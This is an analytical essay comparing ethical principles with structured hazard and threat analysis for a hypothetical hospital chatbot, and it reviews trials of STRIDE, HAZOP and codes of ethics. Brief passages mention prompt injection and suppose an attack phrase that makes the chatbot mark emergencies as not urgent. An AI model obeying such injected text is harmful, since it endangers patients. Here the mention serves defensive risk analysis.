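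The distinction between derivable and indescribable threats is not sharp. Programmers in 2005 knew that attackers could insert commands into a form meant for data, and an imaginative programmer might have extended the idea to a machine that follows instructions in English. People can claim to have foreseen a threat earlier if they describe it more broadly.

### What catalogues and prompts can reach

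A catalogue used as a checklist only helps a team avoid overlooking threats that are already listed. A team that goes line by line through MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, will not forget phishing, but it won't find the flood of invented emergencies there. Attack trees have a similar weakness. According to Shostack + Friends' *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, a post by specialists in threat modelling, the trees give analysts a place to record the routes to an attacker's goal but no guidance for discovering other routes.

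Analysts can find threats that aren't in a catalogue by asking general questions about a model of the system. STRIDE includes both a catalogue, in its threat trees, and general prompts, in its six categories. An analyst who asks about denial of service at the nurses' alert queue has to think about how someone could make the queue useless, and the flood of invented emergencies is an obvious answer. Shostack + Friends warn that without such a routine, people list the threats that come to mind first and stop once they have a few serious ones.

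STPA searches for hazards in the same way, by asking when a control action would be unsafe. For example, the chatbot tells patients that a nurse will read their message. This is dangerous if no nurse reads it soon and a patient who would otherwise have called an ambulance waits at home. This hazard would not appear in a list of component failures or a list of attacks. The car industry's standard on unknown hazards suggests STPA for this kind of search, and *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) describes a trial of it on an autonomous vehicle.

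Both sets of prompts cover only what the analyst's diagram shows. If the diagram ends at the hospital's server, an analyst who asks about denial of service will consider how the server could be crashed but will not consider the nurses. If it shows only patients writing to the chatbot, nobody will ask what happens when a daughter describes her father's symptoms and the chatbot takes them for hers.

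General prompts can also be too broad to help. Shostack + Friends suspect that STRIDE may do no better than brainstorming at revealing threats specific to language models, and expect more specific results from the Berryville Institute's risk analysis of such models. But that analysis lists only threats that someone already knew about. A team would do well to use both general prompts and analyses written for language models.

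Even together they don't guarantee a complete list. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* compares two methods on the same medical service, and analysts using each method found less than half of the hazards found with the other. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, wants analysts to know at least which types of hazard they have not investigated. The hospital's team could meet that standard by recording that its model leaves out relatives and the telephone network, but it could not record hazards that nobody has discovered.

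### Unknown scenarios in the car safety standard

Car makers have a standard that addresses dangers nobody has listed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), covers harm caused by cars that have no fault, for instance when a camera misreads a scene or a driver misunderstands what the car will do. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults and assumes that a car working as intended is safe. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) identifies the explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe situations as the original feature of the preliminary version of ISO 21448.

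The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas. The examples here are for a car that brakes automatically in an emergency.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car brakes for a lorry parked across its lane | The radar takes a manhole cover for an obstacle, and the car brakes hard in fast traffic |
| Unknown | Nobody has thought of the scenario, and the car would cope | Nobody has thought of the scenario, and the car would do something dangerous |

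Developers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios one by one and change the car until the risk is acceptable. They can't do this for unknown scenarios, so the standard requires them to show that the residual risk from those scenarios "meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence", as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) quote it in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. Because the requirement concerns risk rather than the number of scenarios, a thousand situations that almost never occur may matter less than a single common one.

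It may seem impossible to measure the risk from something nobody can describe. The trick is to count the dangerous behaviour and ignore its cause. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain this with the emergency brake, whose main dangerous behaviour is braking for no reason. In ISO's example, the car may not do this more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drivers in a country cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 such collisions, one for every 2 million kilometres. The developers then need a test long enough to rule out a higher rate of false braking. If it happens at random and at a constant rate, and the test cars never do it, the distance is

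test distance = −ln(1 − confidence) × permitted distance per event

For 95% confidence, the first factor is about 3, so the cars must drive 6 million kilometres without once braking for no reason. A hundred test cars, each driving 50,000 kilometres a year, would need about 14 months.

This answers part of the objection. Over 6 million kilometres, the cars will encounter things no engineer imagined, and a car that brakes at one of them fails the test even if nobody can explain why it braked.

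The required driving distance grows quickly, though. If a driverless car must not kill anyone more often than once in 200 million kilometres (another invented figure), the same hundred cars would have to drive for 120 years. Betschinske and colleagues report that the required distance becomes infeasible at higher levels of automation. They examined the known ways to shorten the tests and found that all have substantial shortcomings and none fully replaces driving on real roads.

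The ISO standard also requires less than the arithmetic suggests. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found nothing in its central clauses on risk evaluation and validation strategy that obliges a manufacturer to quantify the risk. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating residual risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticizes the standard for presuming that developers can write a complete enough specification before they release the car.

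The ISO standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of a car's functions, and leaves attacks to a separate standard. This separation makes sense because an attacker who discovers a one-in-a-billion scenario can stage it every day, even though it would rarely happen by accident. Millions of test kilometres without incident therefore provide little evidence about what someone might do on purpose.

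Since no test can show that every hazard has been found, ISO also requires manufacturers to plan before release how they will monitor cars on the road, and to reconsider the risk when a new hazard appears. This can take fewer resources in other fields. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* reports that clinic staff found 16 failure modes that their original FMEA had missed by linking their incident reports to it.

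### Estimating how many hazards two teams have missed

An organisation that can't drive millions of kilometres can still estimate how incomplete its list is. One way is capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They tag some fish, release them, and later see how many fish in a second catch have tags. Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

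Suppose two teams analyse the chatbot separately. Team A finds 30 hazards, team B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Team B has found 18 of team A's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards, the total is 40, because 24 is 60% of 40.

estimated total = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards, so about 4 remain unseen.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) did this with the real hazard lists of two companies competing for a British defence contract. By the end of the assessment phase, the companies had found 46 hazards between them, and the formula gave a total of about 47. Comparing the lists was also useful in itself because it revealed omissions. At one point, one company had listed excessive vibration but missed inadequate ventilation, and the other had done the reverse.

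But somebody has to decide which entries describe the same hazard. One company wrote "human error" where the other had three entries, for stress, poor training and poor manuals. Small matching mistakes can change the estimate a lot. If the person comparing the chatbot lists fails to match three of the 18 shared hazards because the teams worded them differently, the overlap falls to 15. The estimated total rises to 48, the number found appears to be 39, and 9 hazards seem to be missing instead of 4.

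The formula also assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. According to Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, false entries make the estimate too high, and so does dividing the work so that each team looks where the other doesn't. They also explain that the estimate is too low if some items are much easier to find than others, because both teams find the easy ones.

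With hazards, the estimate is more likely to be too low, because teams tend to share training and checklists. Suppose 20 further hazards affect patients who write in a second language, and nobody on either team would think of them. The true total is then 60, but the overlap is still 18 and the estimate is still 40, so the teams will believe they have missed 4 hazards when they have missed 24. A team can get some information about overlooked and derivable threats from capture-recapture, but an indescribable threat cannot appear on either list, so it has no effect on the result.

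The assumptions behind capture-recapture are even less likely to hold when threats are found by machine. Security testers often use fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs until it crashes. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing because the two samples are not independent and it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw.

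### Estimating how often something new will happen

Once a system is in use, its incident records allow another estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose the hospital has recorded 200 incidents with the chatbot and sorted them into types, and 14 of the incidents are the only ones of their type. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next incident will be of a new type is

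14 ÷ 200 = 7%

Of the 200 recorded incidents, 14 are of a type that appears only once. If one of those 14 hadn't happened yet, its type would be missing from the other 199 records. This suggests that about 7% of future incidents will be of a new type. If the hospital records four incidents a week, it should expect a new type roughly every three and a half weeks. This estimate doesn't show how many types of incident exist, but the share of incidents that will be new is often what a manager needs when deciding about a release.

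Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use the formula to estimate from software tests how often users will meet a defect that testers have not seen. They call the result a conservative upper bound, and on average it is one. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure 7.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 57% of the simulated samples, so a developer who treats it as a ceiling will often be wrong. The paper also points out that the formula needs a record of every encounter, because in a list with one entry per defect, every defect appears once and the estimate is 100%.

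The estimate depends on how finely the hospital sorts its incidents. If it splits "misread a message in another language" into a separate type for each language, the number of types seen only once might rise from 14 to 40, and the estimate to 20%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) use a related measure to estimate the share of real situations in which a machine learning system has too little data. That share rose sharply when they divided recordings of people's movements into 78 combinations of activity, sensor tilt and intensity instead of 14 activities.

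Unreported incidents don't count either. A patient who gives up on the chatbot and goes to bed with chest pain may never appear in the records. The 200 incidents also describe the chatbot as it was, so the old 7% may mean very little if the hospital replaces the language model behind it or an attacker starts to target it.

The 7% figure also doesn't measure how bad the new incidents will be, since a misspelt name and a death count equally. Pal and colleagues propose multiplying each situation's probability by a weight for its consequences. This makes sense for rare situations that someone has seen at least once. For situations nobody has seen, somebody would have to guess the weights, even though the hospital would most like to know how severe those unknown dangers are.

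### Judgements inside the scores

Even if the list is complete, the team has to rank it. An FMEA team ranks entries by multiplying each entry's three scores into a risk priority number. The chatbot's list might include two entries, again with invented scores. In one, the chatbot tells a patient having a heart attack to rest, which is very severe, rare and fairly easy to detect. In the other, it gives the wrong opening hours and a patient makes a wasted journey.

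| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a heart attack patient to rest | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Gives the wrong opening hours | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |

The tie depends on treating a possible death as three times as bad as a wasted journey, which nobody at the hospital believes. The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank outcomes without measuring how far apart they are. The team could score the death 90 instead of 9 and keep the same order, but the first failure would then have ten times the priority of the second.

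Shebl and colleagues consider the multiplication mathematically invalid for this reason, and summarise further problems that the engineer Bowles had described. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and some of them, such as 60 and 72, arise from 24 different combinations of scores. Small disagreements about a score can also have big effects. One more point of severity raises the result from 192 to 256 if severity, occurrence and detection are 3, 8 and 8, but only from 192 to 216 if they are 8, 3 and 8.

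Analysts still commonly pick a cut-off and treat only the failures above it as high risk. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 48 of 62 studies used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), whose users typically do this.

Dropping the multiplication would not remove the judgement. Caseley and colleagues compared how severely their two companies rated the 35 shared hazards. The companies agreed on 23. On two, they were three grades apart, with one company rating the hazard negligible and the other rating it catastrophic. Some of the differences had good explanations, such as one company's design using more toxic materials, but a reader could not have told which from the final scores alone.

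### Who decides what counts as a loss

Before any scoring, an STPA team must decide which losses it wants to prevent, because the method does not supply them. If the hospital's team lists only "death or serious injury of a patient", it can carry out every later step correctly and never notice that the chatbot discourages people who are ashamed of their spelling.

ISO 21448 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. Putze and colleagues note that this definition leaves out damage to property and the environment, which some other safety standards include. The definition also leaves out privacy and unequal treatment, so a driverless taxi that avoided poor neighbourhoods could comply fully with the standard.

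Manufacturers then have to decide how much harm is acceptable, and the standard offers several criteria. A positive risk balance means that the car prevents more harm than it causes. "As low as reasonably practicable" means that the maker must keep reducing a risk until further reductions are no longer worth the effort. For example, a braking system that saves 100 lives a year but kills 20 other people would have a positive risk balance. Under the second criterion, the maker would first have to show that it could not reasonably have prevented the 20 deaths. Engineers can calculate both results, but choosing between the criteria is a moral decision. ISO also requires that no known scenario expose specific road users to an unreasonable risk, which is in effect a principle of fairness.

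The choice of losses may also reflect who pays for the analysis. Shostack + Friends observe that much academic work on language model security has been about model theft. Theft matters a great deal to the companies that own the models, but it may matter less to everyone else than whether a model helps someone plan a mass shooting.

This objection seems to me stronger than the one about unknown threats, because a better search for threats would not answer it. Even if a team could list every possible event, it would still need to know which ones are bad.

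### Whether principles cover what analysts miss

Critics of principles reply that principles don't find unknown threats either. Nobody in 2005 would have discovered prompt injection by reading the principle "prevent harm". If incompleteness counts against risk analysis, it counts at least as much against principles, which include no procedure for finding threats.

Defenders of principles can answer that a principle covers threats nobody has identified yet. "Prevent harm" applies to any hazard, including one missing from a list of 36 hazards.

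Suppose an attacker discovers that a harmless-looking phrase makes the chatbot rate every message as not urgent. Before the discovery, a hospital that had adopted the principle "prevent harm" would run the same flawed software as one that had not, because the principle has no effect until someone knows what to do about the flaw. After the discovery, the principle gives patients a ground for complaint, even if the chatbot met every written requirement.

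But a good hazard analysis covers the attack too, because it includes controls that work even when nobody can describe the threat. The team's fifteen-minute limit on how long an emergency message may wait for a nurse applies whatever causes the delay, and the hospital can check whether it is met. Comparing the chatbot's log with emergency admissions would reveal that something was wrong, perhaps weeks before anyone understood the phrase. A telephone number that patients can ring instead would protect some of them from the start.

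Some principles are useful against unknown threats because they specify a control to build. For example, a hospital that follows the OECD's text on overriding and retiring systems will have a way to switch off its chatbot before staff know why they might need to.

Broad principles do have an advantage with kinds of loss that the team left out. The fifteen-minute rule has no bearing on patients who stop mentioning their drinking because they think the chatbot passes everything on to their insurer. Someone who goes through the diagram with a list that includes privacy, autonomy and fairness, and asks at each point who might lose out, has a fair chance of noticing this problem. Used this way, the principles are prompts, much like the six categories in STRIDE, and can help a team find derivable harms. The team has to use them during the analysis, so publishing them on the hospital's website is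 not enough.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear power engineers often use probabilistic risk assessment. They trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to general-purpose AI, which has few failure statistics and no neat set of components. They accept that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm, and they aim to sample the possibilities broadly rather than study a few precisely.

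The assessors start from four aspects of the system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its "affordances" (the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act) and the parts of life it affects. They take one aspect at a time, hold the others fixed and ask what could go wrong if that aspect were as strong as it plausibly could be. For the chatbot, they might suppose it became extremely good at reassuring people. Patients with real symptoms might then trust the chatbot over what they feel. Wisakanto and colleagues would class this as a hazard of competence, since the harm comes from the system doing something well. A team that looks only for malfunctions will tend to miss such hazards.

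A catalogue of known attacks can help assessors think of new ones if they treat its entries as analogies. The entry for phishing in MITRE ATT&CK, for instance, could lead an assessor to think of an AI system that writes a different deceptive message for each victim.

The assessors then trace a path from each aspect to the people it could harm, and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide. For the flood of invented emergencies, they might put the likelihood at 1% to 10% a year and the severity at 1 to 10 seriously harmed patients. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high ones gives a range of 0.01 to 1 patient a year. The range is very wide, but the multiplication is valid because these are real quantities, unlike the scores in a risk priority number. The assessors also write down their evidence and assumptions, so a sceptical reader can see which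 guess the result depends on.

Finally, a workbook combines the estimates into a report card. The total leaves out any scenario that nobody described. For "unknown unknowns", roughly the indescribable threats, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend repeated assessment and an ample safety margin. There are no data for calculating the size of that margin, so the hospital's managers would have to decide whether to pay for a staffed telephone line in case the chatbot fails in a way nobody has thought of.

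## Experiments and measured trials of both approaches

Researchers have tested principles and structured risk analysis in separate experiments. To test principles, they compared the decisions of developers who had just read a code of ethics with those of developers who hadn't. To test risk analysis, they counted how many threats or hazards from a reference list each team found. Many participants were students, and few of the systems studied contained AI.

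### Decisions after reading a code of ethics

For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven vignettes about dilemmas at work. Seven came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, and four from an earlier experiment with business students. In one, a developer with unfinished work can either copy the company's data to a personal hard drive and go home or stay late at the office. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

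All participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the code of ethics of the ACM, the computing association, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the eleven stories, among either students or professionals. This was still true when the researchers left out two students who had barely looked at the code.

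One story resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during inspections. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics chose to write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

The experiment is better at ruling out a large effect than a modest one. With groups of 49 and 56, the researchers had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference on a single story only if the true difference was at least about 27 percentage points. Correcting for testing eleven stories raises that threshold. When students and professionals are combined, the groups differ by 11 to 13 points on four of the stories, but the sample is too small to show whether those gaps are real or due to chance. Some stories also left the code little room to improve participants' choices. In one, only 12 of the 168 participants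 chose to copy the data to their own drive.

Earlier experiments outside software development had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. Nobody appears to have repeated the ACM experiment with AI principles. Unlike the ACM code, these principles are mostly about the system rather than the conduct of the person who builds it.

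The answers also show only what people say they would do. A developer who refuses to write cheating software in a questionnaire faces no pressure from a manager. A bigger limitation for the dispute over AI principles is that every story makes its dilemma explicit. A principle might be most useful for making someone notice a problem, and the experiment could not measure that. The developers of the hospital chatbot, for instance, never considered that it could overload the nurses.

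McNamara and colleagues did find one difference when they asked students afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had chosen to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. A vivid case might influence developers more than a code does, as Mittelstadt's account of medical scandals would suggest. But the researchers did not control which students knew about the scandal, so those who knew may have differed in other ways, or may simply have recognised the respectable answer.

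### Principles in instructions to coding agents

Developers of many software projects now write files of standing instructions for coding agents, which are AI systems that change a program on a developer's behalf. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects.

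These statements are concrete, and most concern the people working on the software rather than its users or society. Accountability mostly means the agent must stop and ask a human for approval. Fairness mostly means accessibility for people with disabilities and versions in other languages. The researchers read 702 samples more closely and found no instruction about discrimination.

So developers can turn values into rules that an agent can follow, at least for values that resemble ordinary good practice. It is less clear that the principles had much influence on those rules. The researchers matched the rules to the principles afterwards, so they would count an instruction to ask before deleting a database under accountability even if the programmer only wanted to protect the database. The survey also did not test whether the agents followed the rules or whether the rules improved the software.

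### How many threats STRIDE teams find

Scandariato and colleagues ran their trial of STRIDE with 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a digital publishing system used by journalists, advertisers and subscribers. They had about 50 pages of documentation, the catalogue of threat trees and roughly ten days. Teams spent an average of 25 hours on the task, about half of it writing up the threats.

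Two security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system and marked the reports against them. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average precision, the share of a team's findings that are correct, was 0.81. Average recall, the share of the applicable threats that a team finds, was 0.36. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour of searching, or 0.9 per hour including the time for writing up.

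Recall varied widely between teams. One team found 53 of 55 threats and another found 8 of 60, while a typical team found about a quarter. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more threats.

In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that already had controls on who could log in and what users could do. Their diagrams were about three times as large. Precision was 0.76, recall was 0.31, and the teams found 0.5 correct threats per hour. These teams did no better than the earlier ones, but four teams are too few for firm conclusions.

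All the missed threats were in the catalogue that the students had been told to use, so they were overlooked threats in the sense of the previous section. Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats that teams kept forgetting and found none. They had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the students, since the tree for denial of service alone has 20 end points, counting those in the trees it refers to. The low recall is therefore a serious criticism of how well novices carry out STRIDE, but not evidence that threat analysis finds only known threats.

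The marking scheme could not have produced such evidence anyway. A threat counted as correct only if the experts could match it to an entry in the catalogue, so any real attack a team identified that was missing from the catalogue would have counted as a mistake and lowered the team's precision.

The trial gives some support to the worry that a long list reassures people too much. The students rated drawing the diagram and matching its elements to the six categories as easy, and finding and documenting the threats as normal in difficulty. In discussions at the final exams, they did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them.

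Scandariato and colleagues had no comparison group, so we don't know how many threats the same students would have found by brainstorming for 25 hours. A recall of 0.36 could be a large improvement on having no method, or no improvement at all. The ACM experiment had a control group, so it is the stronger test in this respect, although its result was disappointing for advocates of principles.

### Variants of STRIDE

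Later experiments compared variants of STRIDE. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reports an experiment in which student teams went through a data flow diagram either one element at a time or one interaction at a time, such as a sensor sending a reading to a server. On average, the element-by-element teams found 62% of the applicable threats and the interaction-by-interaction teams found 49%. Both figures are well above the 36% in the earlier trial, but the system and the marking were different, so the students were not necessarily better analysts.

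Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*. In their experiment, 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, analysed a home monitoring system. The researchers measured precision and speed but not recall.

| | Element by element, 2018 | Interaction by interaction, 2018 | Element by element, 2022 | Interaction by interaction, 2022 |
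|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

The element variant was slightly ahead in 2018 and the interaction variant in 2022, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent and could not establish equivalence. The teams in 2022 were smaller and had about two hours rather than four, which may explain some of the fall in precision. A few teams also lowered the averages considerably, including one that reported 70 threats, of which 63 were wrong. The researchers marked a threat as wrong if the students had left out its description, even when they had matched the right category to the right element, so missing descriptions account for part of the low precision.

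In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed seven experts from the car industry as they analysed a system that updates a vehicle's software through a mobile app. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, which leaves ranking the threats until the end. A team of four used eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first decide which assets matter most and then look only for threats to those. Each team had six hours.

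The eSTRIDE team found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether each attack was feasible. The STRIDE team found more threats of medium and low priority and finished early. A later version of the study, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues' *Finding security threats that matter*, added a second company. Again, the two methods produced the same number of threats in the available time, but eSTRIDE produced twice as many high-priority ones.

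This result bears directly on the defenders' argument that somebody must decide which losses matter. The teams that decided this early spent their hours differently and produced a different list of threats. But each team estimated the priority of the threats in its own report, and people who have just agreed that an asset is vital will tend to rate threats to it as serious. With so few teams, one or two good analysts could also account for the difference.

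### Hazard lists compared with real accidents

Safety engineers in older industries can use past incidents as a reference list, which is better than using a catalogue. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from an accident data bank. For each incident, they asked which contributing factors an analysis of the whole plant would have identified beforehand.

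They considered four methods, including FMEA. Another was the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team takes each section of a plant and asks what would happen if, for example, the pressure were too high. The other two were action error analysis, which covers operators' mistakes, and the management oversight and risk tree, which covers organisational failures.

Together, the methods would have identified 55% of the contributing factors. The share was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the plant's state were the hardest to identify. The analyses would have covered management mainly in general terms, without identifying the particular failure that led to the incident.

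The last figure is worrying for AI, since harm from software such as the hospital chatbot may depend heavily on what staff believe about it and how managers organise their work. But Suokas and Pyy's study predates STPA, which is meant to cover these matters, so the 33% does not measure how well STPA would do. The figures are also judgements made after the accidents, when it is easier to believe that an analyst would have thought of a cause such as a jammed valve, so the true shares may be lower.

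In 1981, Taylor studied how complete a risk analysis procedure was during the construction and operation of a chemical plant, which avoided some of this hindsight. A study that continues into operation can pick up hazards that nobody listed at the design stage. The STRIDE trials could not do this because they ended when the students handed in their reports.

Another approach is to compare two teams. Caseley and colleagues had independent auditors compare the hazard lists of their two competing defence contractors halfway through the assessment phase and at the end. Halfway through, the companies had together listed 56 different hazards for the basic system. One had listed 45 and the other 33, and only 22 were on both lists. By the end, each company had listed nearly nine in ten of the hazards on the two lists combined.

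The teams were experienced safety engineers with similar budgets, working from the same requirements and safety standard. Yet their lists shared fewer than half their hazards at the midpoint, which suggests that one early analysis by one competent team is a poor basis for a design. Part of the later improvement in overlap may be due to how the lists were compared, because different auditors matched them on the two occasions and the second did not see the first one's results. The companies had also chosen different designs, so some hazards applied to only one design.

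Caseley and colleagues also report earlier measurements by Suokas, in which analysts using HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one of those earlier case studies, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards.

The largest gaps appear in MacGregor's *Results Matter*, which re-examines three HAZOP reviews from the oil and gas industry. MacGregor, who runs an engineering firm and promotes a rival method, Process Flow Failure Modes, applied that method to the same facilities. Its users follow the flow of material through the plant and ask what happens as each component fails. The HAZOP teams had listed 822 possible causes of trouble across the three facilities, 49% as many as the 1,682 listed with the rival method.

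The ratio of the two totals does not show how much the lists overlap. MacGregor checked the overlap for the largest facility, a unit that heats heavy oil to break it down into lighter products. The rival method found 1,470 causes there. The HAZOP team had found about 30% of these and missed the other 1,024, but it had also found 95 causes that the rival method missed.

Many of the missing causes were familiar ones, such as fire, which two of the three HAZOP reviews left out. The teams also tended to treat a power cut as covered once they had considered the failure of each pump, although a power cut can stop several pumps at once. HAZOP had an advantage in the smallest review because the team knew where the equipment stood and how staff maintained it, and they named five causes that nobody could have worked out from the drawings.

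MacGregor has an obvious interest in the result, and a longer list of causes does not necessarily make a plant safer. But MacGregor cites an outside review of 21 major accidents in the United States between 1998 and 2008 that supports the general concern. The most frequent contributing factor was failure to identify a credible cause during the hazard analysis.

The shares in these trials look comparable but come from very different reference lists.

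| Trial | Who searched | Reference list | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 10 student teams using STRIDE | Applicable threats in the STRIDE catalogue | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 4 student teams using STRIDE | The same catalogue | 31% |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Student teams using two variants of STRIDE | Applicable threats in each team's diagram | 62% and 49% |
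| Suokas and Pyy | Nobody; the researchers judged four methods afterwards | Factors that contributed to 69 incidents | 55% |
| Caseley and colleagues, midpoint | 2 companies | Hazards that either company had listed | 80% and 59% |
| Caseley and colleagues, end | 2 companies | Hazards that either company had listed | 87% and 89% |
| MacGregor, largest facility | 1 HAZOP team | Causes found with a rival method | About 30% |

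Averaging these results would be a mistake because the studies measured performance differently. The defence companies do well partly because a hazard that both missed does not count against either. The oil and gas team does badly partly because the rival method splits causes finely. Only Suokas and Pyy used events that had actually happened, and their list leaves out later accidents.

The trials do support the modest claim that teams following a structured method often miss a large share of the hazards other people were able to name. Critics of principles who present risk analysis as the rigorous alternative should expect the same from a single analysis of an AI system, which is less familiar than an oil well.

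### Language models and tools that list harms

Language models could in principle reduce the work these searches take, but some recent tests give them the easier task of classifying threats. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested whether five commercial models could match a named threat to its STRIDE categories. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) compared models trained on security and telecommunications texts with general ones, also on classification. Correctly classifying "password theft" as spoofing shows that a model can apply the category, but not that it would identify password theft from a diagram, which is what recall measures.

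*Farsight* (2024) comes closer to the question about AI harms. It evaluates a tool that helps people anticipate harms while they are still trying out ideas for an AI application. The evaluation involved 42 people in various roles at a large American technology company. It compared the full tool with a lighter version, which has only a warning symbol and a sidebar, and with resources that developers of such applications commonly use. Testing two versions is a good idea because showing people a list of harms may have a different effect from making them work on the list themselves. But the participants were judging early prototypes, so the researchers could study which harms people imagined but could not check them against harms that occurred in use.

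Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that the wording of instructions limits which harms people or AI agents can find when they deliberately attack an AI system. A researcher who asks one group to "look for attacks" and another to "consider fairness" therefore partly determines what each group will find.

### What a direct comparison would have to measure

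No published study appears to have applied both principles and structured risk analysis to the same AI system and compared the results. The closest is an observation by Scandariato and colleagues, whose four third-year teams wrote requirements for logging in and for access rights before and after carrying out the STRIDE analysis.

The first set of requirements was thin. The instructions asked for requirements about logging in, but every team assumed that a login system existed. After using STRIDE, the teams asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. They also noticed that the system should prove its identity to customers, so that nobody could trick them with a fake site. Some of the new requirements were too narrow because they protected a particular database rather than the information in it.

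This fits the critics' view that people who have only a general aim write vague requirements. But the students knew the system better the second time and had spent many more hours on it, which might have improved their requirements even without STRIDE. They also started from a method for writing security requirements, not from a list of ethical principles.

A proper trial could use the hospital chatbot. Researchers would randomly assign teams to four groups and give every team the same documents and the same number of hours. The first group would list what could go wrong without using a set method. The second would use the European expert group's questionnaire, the third would use STPA and STRIDE, and the fourth would use all three. The first group is essential because it would show whether either approach is better than thinking hard without one.

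The hardest part of a trial is choosing the reference list of problems. A list of attacks would favour STRIDE, and a list of rights would favour the questionnaire. Suppose, with invented figures, that teams using the questionnaire find 20% of the attacks and faults and 80% of the harms to privacy and fairness, while teams using risk analysis find 60% of the attacks and faults and 20% of the harms. The approach that finds more problems overall would then depend on how many of each kind are on the list.

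| Reference list of 40 harms | Questionnaire | Risk analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 attacks and faults, 10 harms to privacy and fairness | 14 found (35%) | 20 found (50%) |
| 10 attacks and faults, 30 harms to privacy and fairness | 26 found (65%) | 12 found (30%) |

The teams did the same work in both rows, but the winner changes. Researchers would therefore have to report each kind of harm separately. They would also do well to build the list from incidents at hospitals that already use similar chatbots, and to have nurses, patients and security testers add to it before any team starts. If a team reports a harm that isn't on the list, judges who don't know which method the team used should decide whether it is real. Otherwise the trial would repeat the flaw in the STRIDE marking and penalise the discoveries that matter most to the dispute.

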